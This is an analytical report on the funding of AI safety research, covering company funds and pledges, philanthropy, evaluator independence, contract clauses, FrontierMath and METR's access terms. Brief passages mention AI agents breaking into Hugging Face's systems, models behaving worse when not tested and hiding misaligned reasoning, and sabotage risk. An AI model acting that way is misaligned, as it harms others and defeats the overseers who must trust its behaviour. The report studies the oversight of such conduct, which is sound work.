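Stockholders have almost certainly approved the plan since then. According to Canelakes, Anthropic's registration statement for the IPO shows that the company has contributed 846.8 million shares, which was 5% of the total at the end of June. Anthropic is not known to have announced a vote, but stockholders may have approved the plan without a meeting. The company was still private in October, and Delaware law generally allows stockholders to act by written consent. Pollard (2026) still described the 5% as a plan on 22 November in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes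 for a charitable windfall*, though that wording may come from earlier coverage.

Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the IPO price, so the first increase could come at about $124.50 a share. The fund would then hold about 7% of the company, worth $148 billion on the June share count, more than double its $70 billion value at the IPO price.

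The board doesn't have to add anything. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four of the board's seven directors, and its trustees should have no financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The decision therefore depends somewhat less on what shareholders want.

Anthropic set up the fund as a limited liability company that it wholly owns, instead of a charity. It says this will make it easier to switch between forms of giving. It has also promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. But because Anthropic owns the fund, it still controls the shares, and outsiders gain nothing until the fund pays out.

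The structure could also make the grants hard to trace. Anthropic's fund is not a charity and will not have to file the kind of tax return that revealed OpenAI's Fast Grants payments, so the public may have to rely on Anthropic or the recipients to disclose each grant.

Anthropic has not named any recipients or said who will run the fund, though it has promised more information about the fund's governance in the coming months. Safety research may not be a priority for the fund. In the announcement, Anthropic said it keeps work with both public and commercial value inside the company, such as research on AI safety and interpretability. Its main example of what the fund might do was to help workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

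That reasoning allows for outside safety research with little commercial value, such as a critical study of Anthropic's own models. But the company's other recent commitments are mostly for different causes. It has pledged $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first recipients included a food bank and a homeless shelter. It has also pledged $150 million for Claude Corps, which places early-career workers at nonprofits to help the organizations use AI.

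### Employees and founders

Anthropic's employees are a more likely source of money for safety research than its fund. About half of them take part in the donation programme. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) notes that the founders and some employees have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it will do the most good. Many of its supporters consider reducing AI risk a leading cause. Pollard reports that nonprofits working on global health and animal welfare also hope to receive some of the money, so safety groups will face competition.

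Employees of a frontier developer can often judge technical research better than ordinary donors, but they are also likely to know the researchers personally and may favour the methods their own company uses. The evaluator Transluce discloses what share of its income comes from developers' employees, while METR, another evaluator, refuses their donations.

The founders have promised more than the employees but are less firmly committed. They pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which was worth about $79 billion at the last private price and $112 billion at the IPO price. In the registration statement, Anthropic describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not chosen recipients or dates, and they may have to wait until November 2027 to sell some of their shares.

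Anthropic's founders can also give away most of their shares and keep their voting power. The seven founders jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Sataua explains that each founder keeps a say in how to use those votes by retaining just 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the IPO. An evaluator could therefore receive money from someone who no longer has much financial interest in Anthropic but still helps to run it.

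Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good, counting both the fund and the earlier pledges, according to the Associated Press. The separate estimates for the fund, the founders, the employees and the matching shares add up to about 18%, so the company's figure is plausible. However, that figure includes many shares that their owners could still decide to keep.

### The OpenAI Foundation

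The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints OpenAI's board and owns 26% of the company, a stake that Olson valued at about $130 billion. Under an earlier name, the nonprofit paid the Superalignment Fast Grants in 2024.

The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", which The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) explains as ways to minimise the risks of AI. The Foundation did not say how quickly it would spend the money. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, published before applications reopened in June 2026, promised at least $1 billion over the next year for life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and other programmes. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would last 25 years.

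It is unclear how much of this has gone to safety research. The best-documented spending is the $50 million People-First AI Fund for nonprofits, which OpenAI promised in July 2025 and which amounts to 0.2% of the $25 billion. One of the first 208 recipients, a youth orchestra organisation in Pittsburgh, received $90,000 and proposed exploring an app that would add bookmarks to rehearsal recordings. The second set of grants, worth $9.5 million, supports groups working on problems such as medical debt, rare diseases and local journalism. Some of these projects use AI in valuable ways, but none of those the Foundation describes is safety research. The Foundation has committed another $50 million to the same fund for 2026.

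The Foundation may be funding safety research through its AI resilience work, but it gives no separate figure for that research. "AI resilience" is a broad term that could cover protecting hospitals from cyberattacks as well as studying whether models deceive their developers. The $4.93 million in Fast Grants, about 0.02% of the $25 billion, is still the clearest example of this nonprofit paying for external safety research.

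### Coefficient Giving and Redwood Research

Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety research. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic.

According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Coefficient Giving granted $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside organisation to investigate. Philanthropy had already paid to build a team with the expertise OpenAI needed. The grant also meant that Redwood didn't have to depend on OpenAI for income, although it is unclear whether OpenAI paid it for the investigation.

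Much of Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune came from Facebook, so the grant to Redwood can't simply be attributed to Anthropic shares. It is also unclear how much of Anthropic they or their charities now own. A US prospectus has to list directors, executives and anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting shares, but smaller investors can go unnamed. Even a 0.1% stake would have been worth about $1.5 billion at the IPO price, roughly 40 times the grant to Redwood.

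The companies that fund safety research also own parts of one another. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports from the final prospectus that Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering and Google held 13.4%. Microsoft also bought shares. These shares carry no vote on general matters but have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares. Competition among the donors to a pooled fund is therefore weaker protection than it appears. Google's stake, for example, is worth about $200 billion, so Google has a financial reason to hope that a study does not damage Anthropic.

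Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compares to the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations. His projection assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, and OpenAI is not known to have done so yet. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe published an estimate of at least $37 billion a year. The two estimates probably rely on many of the same valuations and pledges, so their agreement is only modest evidence that either is right.

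Forty billion dollars would be about 6% of the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025. It would be split among all the causes the donors care about, and safety research might receive only a small part. Even that could transform a field in which $36 million is a very large grant.

Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI will come to depend on the value of AI companies. If their shares fell sharply, donors would have less to give just when the companies might be cutting their own safety budgets, and outside research would be less able to make up for those cuts.

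### Whether a charity removes the conflict

Money from shares often passes through a charity before it reaches an evaluator. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that routing the money this way does not make the evaluator independent. The paper responds to an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations. The letter called on frontier developers to use "meaningfully independent" embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access close to an employee's.

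Bak-Coleman mapped the connections between AI companies, charities and the Forum's members. He found that wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all of them. Page Hedley, for instance, worked for OpenAI and the funder Longview Philanthropy before co-founding Guidelight, one of the Forum's members. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if a charity similarly stood between oil companies and the groups that assess them.

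Bak-Coleman borrows his standard from METR's conflict-of-interest policy. METR asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust an assessment materially less. METR wrote this test for staff working on its risk assessments, but Bak-Coleman applies it to funding and careers across the field.

The map doesn't show that any donor has changed an evaluator's findings, and Bak-Coleman says his argument is about structure and public trust, regardless of anyone's intentions. A funder has influence over findings if it can reward welcome results or punish unwelcome ones. An evaluator depends on a company's success if its income is likely to fall when the company does badly, even if no donor ever reads its reports. A safeguard against one of these problems may do little about the other.

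Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some investors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. Those investors can no longer keep the profits, but the charity will still have less to give if the price falls. A charity with $1 billion of Anthropic shares would have lost about $85 million on 20 November, when the price fell by 8.5%. One that had already sold its shares and bought a broad mix of investments would have lost little from that fall. Selling the shares therefore reduces the dependence more than transferring them does.

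Some donors give up any control over what their grantees publish. This protects well against direct influence over findings, although a grantee may still worry about renewal. It doesn't make the grantee less dependent on the value of the AI company's shares, but that dependence is probably only a weak incentive to soften any single report. Suppose an evaluator with a $20 million budget published something so damaging that Anthropic's shares fell by 10%. If all the evaluator's donors cut their giving in proportion, it would lose $2 million, and the report might attract new donors.

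The effect on the whole field could be larger. People who think nobody should build more powerful AI are less likely to have worked at Anthropic or invested in it, so they will control less of this money. Groups that try to make AI development safer may therefore grow faster than groups that want to stop it, even if no donor pressures anyone.

Having several donors helps only if their wealth comes from different sources. An evaluator might receive a quarter of its income each from an Anthropic founder, a group of Anthropic employees, an early investor and the Public Benefit Fund. No single donor could close it down, but a collapse in Anthropic's share price might. Government money, or donations from people who made their fortunes elsewhere, would provide much better protection. Coefficient Giving is somewhere in between because it has money that came from Facebook.

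Redwood's investigation shows how hard it can be to predict the direction of a bias. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so an Anthropic shareholder might welcome harsh findings about OpenAI's agents. But the same findings could lead to stricter rules that reduce the value of both companies. A reasonable outsider would probably be more skeptical of an assessment of Anthropic by a group that relied on donations from Anthropic's employees.

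Coefficient Giving was also funding work on AI risk before Anthropic was founded in 2021, so it can't have entered the field to protect Anthropic shares. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the whole structure is a front for the industry, but it addresses Bak-Coleman's point about trust less well, because the public can't tell how much the donors now stand to gain or lose. Charities that fund evaluators could fix much of this by publishing how much of their own and their main donors' wealth is in AI companies, and when they plan to sell those holdings.

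## How large the outside funding is beside the companies' own budgets

OpenAI has announced about $24.5 million for outside safety research since late 2023, roughly 0.25% of its revenue in one recent quarter. Any such percentage is rough because no frontier developer publishes a full safety budget and the announcements cover different periods. Companies also count credits at list price and announce money that they may pay out over several years. The percentage can change severalfold depending on how one handles these problems.

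### OpenAI's $24.5 million

OpenAI made four promises over 33 months, totaling $24.5 million: $10 million for the Superalignment Fast Grants, $2 million for research on mental health, $7.5 million for the Alignment Project and $5 million for research on teenagers. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reported revenue of $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

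Comparing almost three years of OpenAI's promises with three months of its revenue makes the company look more generous than it is. Its revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Revenue Surges To $13 Bln, But Losses Continue To Mount*. Revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Information reports*, and $6.7 billion in the second. The total from January 2024 to September 2026 is about $39.2 billion, and the $24.5 million OpenAI promised is 0.06% of that.

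OpenAI also spends about twice what it earns. Dina gives an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, which implies spending of about $20.9 billion. At that rate, OpenAI spent $24.5 million every two and a half hours.

Eric Schmidt contributed some of the $24.5 million, but OpenAI did not state his share of the Fast Grants. The table shows how much difference his share could make.

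| Compared with | All $24.5 million | If Schmidt paid half of the Fast Grants | If Schmidt paid for all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 ($10 billion) | 0.25% | 0.20% | 0.15% |
| Spending, third quarter of 2026 ($20.9 billion) | 0.12% | 0.09% | 0.07% |
| Revenue, January 2024 to September 2026 ($39.2 billion) | 0.06% | 0.05% | 0.04% |

The bottom row is the fairest comparison, since it matches the promises to the period in which OpenAI made them.

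The four promises leave out some of OpenAI's smaller ones. Its grants for democratic inputs, cybersecurity and policy, and the nonprofit's payments to the AI Safety Fund and the Center for AI Safety, bring the total to about $30 million. OpenAI does not disclose what it spends on research credits, its Safety Fellowship or fees for outside testers, so the true figure is higher.

The largest omission from the $24.5 million is OpenAI's NextGenAI, which SiliconANGLE (2025) described as $50 million in funding, computing and API credits for academics at 15 research institutions. Including it would triple the total. But it supports academic research in general, not only safety, and OpenAI gave one figure for all three kinds of support, so outsiders can't separate the cash from the rest.

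The payments that outsiders can trace total $4.93 million, about a fifth of the $24.5 million. They appear in the nonprofit's tax return for 2024, and OpenAI has probably paid more by now.

### What the companies spend on safety inside

Anthropic estimated that internal safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research and development took about 12%.

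Converting 6% into dollars requires a guess. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. That includes the cost of running Claude for customers, and the published summary doesn't give the split between customers and research, so the first estimate in the table uses a wide range.

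The other two estimates are for staff, at an assumed cost of $500,000 to $1 million per person per year. The lower figure is the most that Anthropic's Residency pays.

| Internal safety work | Estimate per year | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computing for safety | $600 million to $1.8 billion | 6% of research computing, if research uses between a quarter and three quarters of the third quarter's spending, continued for a year |
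| Anthropic's safety staff who were once its fellows | $25 million to $70 million | The 50 to 70 people estimated to have joined from the fellowship, multiplied by the cost per person |
| OpenAI's superalignment team in May 2024 | $12.5 million to $25 million | The 25 or so people Fortune reported, multiplied by the cost per person |

All three estimates have serious weaknesses. A single week may be unusual, especially if Anthropic was training a large model then, which would have lowered the share for safety. The row for former fellows covers only part of Anthropic's safety staff and may count people who have since left. The superalignment row is more than two years old and leaves out OpenAI's other safety staff.

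Computing is also an imperfect measure of effort. Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. So a company could employ many safety researchers and still devote only a small share of its chips to their work.

Anthropic's outside safety funding is small next to even the lowest estimate of what it spends on computing for safety. Its fellowships have cost roughly $23 million to $25 million since early 2025, and it has promised $5 million for research on users' wellbeing. Spread evenly, the total is about $16 million or $17 million a year. If Anthropic now spends at twice that rate, the annual figure could be $34 million. Outside funding would then be between about 1% and 6% of what Anthropic spends on computing for safety.

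This range would be lower if it included internal salaries, and higher if it included Anthropic's undisclosed gifts to pooled funds, its research credits and its payments to evaluators. Including the $1 billion Anthropic has promised for evaluation would raise it far more.

OpenAI has not published what share of its computing goes to safety, so no comparable estimate is possible for it. The closest figure comes from *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), which covers monitoring that OpenAI introduced in the summer of 2026. If the 20% applies to the cost of whatever work OpenAI monitors, monitoring about $120 million of computing would cost as much as all four of its promises to outside researchers combined.

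Monitoring, though, is a cost of operating AI safely and only partly research. Anthropic's monitoring systems covered more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026 and blocked about 0.002% of the actions, IT之家 reported. A company that counts monitoring as safety spending will report a much larger safety budget than one that counts only research, even if their researchers have the same resources. Outsiders may eventually be able to check such claims at Anthropic. The company says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have embedded evaluators monitor key metrics, including how it allocates computing.

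Neither company's outside funding seems to be limited by what it can afford. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public. Its fellowships and wellbeing grants total about 0.02% of that. Most of the cash is not spare, because Anthropic has roughly $800 billion in computing commitments, but doubling its outside safety funding would make no visible difference to its finances.

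### Anthropic's $200 million for economic research

The estimates for Anthropic exclude its largest research fund. In June 2026 the company committed $200 million to the Economic Futures Research Fund, which Fortune (2026) reported with "scant details". The research agenda that followed in July shows the money is for studying which policies would help people through the economic changes AI may cause.

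Anthropic expects to fund mainly projects of $5 million to $30 million, so the fund might support between 7 and 40 of them. It won't directly fund anything below $1 million, partly because it found many small grants hard to manage. The Fast Grants payments in OpenAI's tax return total slightly less than $5 million, the low end of what Anthropic expects to spend on a single project.

These projects cost so much because many of them test a policy by carrying it out. Researchers could run a trial of unconditional income, for example, or offer guaranteed jobs to people who have lost theirs. A trial that gave 500 people $1,500 a month for two years would pay participants $18 million, not counting the cost of the research. Much of the $200 million may therefore go to participants and the organisations that run the programmes.

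Whether this is safety research depends on how broadly one defines the risks of AI. Mass unemployment would be a serious harm, and a fund that helped governments prevent it could do a lot of good. But a study of retraining schemes can't show whether a model deceives its users or could help someone make a weapon. Researchers who work on those problems could rarely apply for this money with their existing projects.

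Counting the fund as safety research would raise Anthropic's total from about $30 million to about $230 million. It would also make Anthropic look far more generous than OpenAI, since $200 million is about 1.2% of Anthropic's reported third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. That comparison would also be unfair because, as Dina notes, Anthropic's revenue includes sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales.

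If the comparison includes the $200 million, the other side should include what governments and foundations spend on research into unemployment and retraining, which they have funded for decades. It is simpler to leave economic research out of both sides.

### Money from other sources

Outside safety groups now raise much more from philanthropy than OpenAI has offered. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, almost three times OpenAI's $24.5 million. METR refuses donations from developers' employees, so none of that money should have come from them.

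METR's funding has grown quickly. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each of its three main areas of work in 2026, or about $15 million in total. It has since raised nearly five times that total, although some of the money may be for later years.

Resolution, the new alignment nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, has an even larger grant of $160 million. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the group needs. The full grant is more than six times OpenAI's $24.5 million, but it would cover only about one to three months of Anthropic's estimated spending on computing for safety.

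Coefficient Giving's commitments are large enough to noticeably affect the whole field's funding total. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the funder reports committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and developing the field. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its staff have also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. That sum may include the $36 million that Stan reported.

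Coefficient Giving's grants, like the companies' pledges, are promises. Its renewal for Epoch AI is worth $68 million over three years, and Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from October 2026, almost exactly a third of that. It is therefore reasonably fair to compare the two, as long as neither is treated as money already spent.

The next table shows estimates of how much frontier developers have put into outside safety research since 2023, again excluding Anthropic's pledge for evaluation. The low estimate assumes that Schmidt paid for all the Fast Grants and leaves out work on users, policy and ordinary cybersecurity. The high estimate includes all of these and counts each pledge in full.

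| Source | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, including its gifts to pooled funds | $8.5 million | $30 million |
| Anthropic's fellowships and wellbeing grants | $23 million | $30 million |
| Other company money in the AI Safety Fund and Alignment Project, and the multi-agent call | Not disclosed; counted as zero | $28 million |
| **Total** | **$31.5 million** | **$88 million** |

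The high figure for the shared funds is deliberately generous. It counts the rest of the AI Safety Fund and the whole multi-agent call as company money, even though charities and a government agency contributed to them. It also includes 40% of the Alignment Project as an assumed company share. However, both totals omit credits and evaluation fees that the companies have not disclosed.

Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2024 to 2026 total about $1.5 billion, and the companies' direct support equals roughly 2% to 6% of that. The percentage could be somewhat higher for research alone, because some of Coefficient Giving's money pays for training and other work to develop the field. Including Anthropic's $200 million for economic research would raise the range to 15% to 19%.

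The field as a whole therefore depends very little on direct company grants for money, though it still needs the companies for access to their models. If OpenAI ended all of its grant programmes, Coefficient Giving could replace the funding with less than a month's commitments at its 2026 rate. Particular groups can still depend considerably on company grants. A university laboratory that had already hired two doctoral students with a Fast Grant, for example, could lose that support, since a new funder might not choose the same laboratory.

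A change in Coefficient Giving's priorities or its donors' wealth is a greater financial risk than the end of any company programme, because it would affect far more researchers. Part of that wealth may still be in Anthropic shares. Coefficient Giving is also Resolution's only funder so far. Resolution hopes to raise money from a mixture of sources later, but two possibilities it mentions are the OpenAI Foundation and donations that follow Anthropic's IPO.

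## What the contracts and access agreements say

Researchers can replace most of a developer's money with funding from other sources, but only the developer can let them study its unreleased models and internal records. The terms of that access can determine whether the public learns what they find.

Suppose the computer scientist and two doctoral students studying whether models recognise tests sign a sponsored research agreement. The developer gives them early access to a new model, and they find that it behaves much worse when a prompt doesn't look like a test. Most clauses in a typical agreement have a legitimate purpose, but many could also delay or prevent publication of this finding.

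### Deliverables and ownership

The deliverables clause lists what the researchers must hand over, so that the developer doesn't pay for work that isn't done. If the only deliverable is a report to the company, the research may never be published. The group has met its obligations once it submits the report, and its students may have to move to the next funded project before they can write a paper. OpenAI's grants for research on teenagers allow this, since recipients must report to the company but need not publish. Epoch AI, which does some paid work for developers, asks whether the results will be public before it accepts a project. It makes exceptions, for example when it advises governments on sensitive topics.

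An ownership clause protects a company's claim to inventions it has paid for, though a university can usually satisfy that claim by offering an option to license them. Ownership matters more when the research produces a test. If a developer owned a research group's test scenarios, it could stop the group from running them on a competitor's model or sharing them with another university that wanted to repeat the experiment. It could also train its next model on them, which might raise the model's score without improving its behaviour. The Alignment Project avoids most of these problems by letting researchers own their results and taking a free licence for itself.

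### Confidentiality, review and redaction

Confidentiality clauses protect unreleased models, security measures and users' data. How much they restrict research depends on what counts as confidential. OpenAI's contracts with outside testers treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, so a group under those terms would need permission to quote any answer from one.

Confidentiality also limits what researchers can say outside their papers. As of February 2026, METR's internal policy includes the instruction "Don't comment on labs based on non-public info." Staff may point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but they should avoid remarking that no company is close to having a certain ability, except in official communication. METR also warns them that confirming it *lacks* access to something can give information away. These rules are sensible for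 an organisation that handles several competitors' secrets, and companies would probably share less without them. But they also prevent some of the people who know most about unreleased models from answering journalists and legislators frankly.

Publication review gives a company time to notice a secret disclosed by accident or an invention it wants to patent. Giving the company thirty days to comment on a draft would do little harm. A right to approve the draft is much more dangerous, because the company can block a paper by refusing permission or never replying. Even approval can come too late to prevent harm, since after a two-month wait the model may already have millions of users.

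Universities usually insist on the freedom to publish. US export-control law gives them another reason, because it largely exempts research that scientists are free to publish, and a university that lets a sponsor veto publication can lose the exemption. Evaluators not affiliated with a university have to negotiate for the same freedom.

A right to redact is milder than a veto because the company removes only certain passages and the rest is published. Redaction can protect a real secret while still letting researchers publish their conclusion, but readers then have to take some of the evidence on trust. If nobody marks the cuts, readers may not realise that anything is missing.

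### The funder's name, limits on use, and termination

A company may want to keep its sponsorship secret because the project would reveal a product it hasn't announced. But neither readers nor the people whom researchers recruit to help can take the funding into account if they don't know about it.

Limits on use stop researchers from using a grant to copy a product cheaply. They can also rule out useful methods, as when OpenAI barred early-access researchers from training another model on its models' outputs. Contracts should also limit what the company can do, since researchers often give it unpublished data or test questions.

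A termination clause lets a company cut off someone who leaks or misuses a model. If the clause doesn't require a reason, the company can also stop an embarrassing experiment before the researchers have enough results to publish. Refusing to renew an agreement can have a similar effect if the people deciding have read the findings and disliked them.

The table suggests wording that would protect a company's legitimate interests with less risk to the research.

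| Clause | Safer wording |
|---|---|
| Deliverables | The researchers will publish a report. Payment depends on completing the work, whatever the result. |
| Ownership | The researchers own the data, tests and code. The company receives a non-exclusive licence. |
| Confidentiality | Only the listed kinds of information are confidential. The researchers' conclusions are not, and model outputs cease to be confidential when the company releases the model. |
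| Publication review | The company has 30 days to comment. The researchers may then publish, whether or not it has replied. |
| Redaction | The company may remove only the listed kinds of information. The researchers may say where it did so and whether the missing material affects their conclusions. |
| Disclosure of the funder | Either side may disclose the funding, the amount and any access to data at any time. |
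| Limits on use | The company will not use the researchers' unpublished tests to train or tune its models. |
| Termination and renewal | The company may end access early only for a breach that it states in writing. The researchers may still publish and may disclose that access has ended. People who have not seen the findings decide on renewal. |

Developers might object most to the last row, because a company that suspects a leak has to act immediately. It could suspend access first and give its reasons within a few days.

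### FrontierMath

FrontierMath shows what can go wrong when a contract keeps the funder's identity secret. The test consists of several hundred original, very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with dozens of mathematicians. When Epoch introduced it in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of the problems. Epoch kept most of the problems secret so that models couldn't learn the answers in training.

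On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25% on the test. Around the same time, Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's financial support. It then emerged that OpenAI had also commissioned and owned 300 of the problems and had access to most of the solutions.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, explained in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the source of the funding or OpenAI's access until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and hadn't told them which one. Some of them had therefore written problems for OpenAI without knowing it, and might have refused if they had known.

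OpenAI had only verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. There is no evidence that it broke this promise. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, lower than in OpenAI's test, but the model, the amount of computing and the set of problems all seem to have differed, so the gap is weak evidence of cheating. More importantly, outsiders had no good way to check whether OpenAI kept its promise. A company can also gain an advantage from test questions without training on them, for instance by using them to choose between versions of a model. Epoch's best protection was a set of about 50 problems whose solutions it withheld from OpenAI.

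Besiroglu said that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with its contributors. Epoch now says it is "committed to disclosing any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry". Before taking on a partner, it also asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. Its website lists the original FrontierMath contract and two later projects for OpenAI: an audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for a related set of open problems.

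Epoch's disclosure commitment is a real improvement, but it leaves some gaps. Epoch gives the size of each large donation but not what developers pay for commissioned work, so readers can't tell how much of its income comes from OpenAI. The commitment also sets no deadline for disclosure. In 2024, Epoch disclosed OpenAI's role only after mathematicians had written the problems and readers had formed their first impressions of the test. A promise to name the funder before recruiting any contributors would have prevented most of the harm.

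### How METR's terms changed

METR has worked with developers for longer than most evaluators, under agreements that have gradually given it more freedom to speak.

| Work | What the company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early pilots on GPT-4 and Claude | Keep all findings confidential | METR had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies |
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Review the text before publication | Anthropic changed nothing |
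| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Approve the use of its non-public evidence; leave the project silently | METR published the report |
| Summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Review and edit the text | METR approved the final version |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment report, October 2026 | Veto publication; redact any part | Anthropic redacted nothing |
| Assessment of research acceleration, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

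In the early pilots, METR's staff, then part of the Alignment Research Center, could not fine-tune GPT-4 or test the final version. METR later asked people not to describe this work as an audit. Under the confidentiality agreements, it had no right to warn the public if it found something alarming.

By 2025 METR could publish a detailed assessment of Anthropic's argument that its Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed several of the arguments for it.

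Confidential access allowed METR to correct one of Anthropic's claims. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not pushed the models to hide misaligned thoughts in their written reasoning. Anthropic at first said such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. However, METR could not publish the company's answers, and it managed to interview only one employee to check them.

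Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions to the company's own report. METR found the redactions reasonable after considering their scope, the reasons for them, whether they were fairly balanced against the public interest, and whether they affected any of its disagreements with Anthropic. METR (2026) applied the same four criteria to Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 the following March. But a company can avoid this scrutiny by leaving evidence out of a report from the start. In an updated review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR did not judge whether the company was right to omit the non-public evidence it had relied on.

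Anthropic checked METR's 2025 review before publication because of a mutual confidentiality agreement. METR had an "informal understanding" that Anthropic would look only for leaks and would not try to approve the conclusions. Such an understanding is much weaker than a written limit, and the review was an easy test of it because it was mostly favourable. A harder test came in May 2026, when METR (2026) published its view that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a poorly designed staff survey.

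The Frontier Risk Report of the same month had a different weakness. METR needed each participating company's approval to use its non-public evidence, and a company could withdraw without METR announcing it. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether an absent company had never taken part or had left after seeing an unwelcome draft. If the companies with the worst findings were the most likely to leave, the report would make the industry look safer than it was.

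METR sometimes had less control over short summaries. It wrote the first draft of the one on Claude Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic could edit the text before including it in its own document about the model. METR (2026) disclosed this when it republished the summary.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic gave the six-person team equipment and office space. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) says Anthropic has no veto over the team's analysis. The company can still require redactions in certain sensitive categories, but METR may comment on the redactions.

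The improvement is clearest in comparison with a review that METR published five days later under the older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. Anthropic gave up a power that it is not known to have used against METR, but the change still matters because an evaluator who can't be overruled has less reason to soften a draft in advance.

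### The redactions of November 2026

In its next large assessment, METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees at the company from 12 August to 29 October, and that they conducted about 15 interviews. METR did most of the work before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, so the assessment is only a partial test of it.

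METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3. METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can examine only part of the case for METR's conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

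METR describes Anthropic's right as covering "any non-public information", which sounds considerably broader than a few sensitive categories. METR started in August, so it may have been working under different terms. But even a short list of categories would not have helped much if it included commercially sensitive information, since almost everything worth knowing about a company's research speed is useful to its competitors.

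Anthropic's reason is plausible. Details of how AI speeds up its research could help other companies do the same, which might make the industry more dangerous. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, so an outsider can't easily tell which concern led to a particular redaction.

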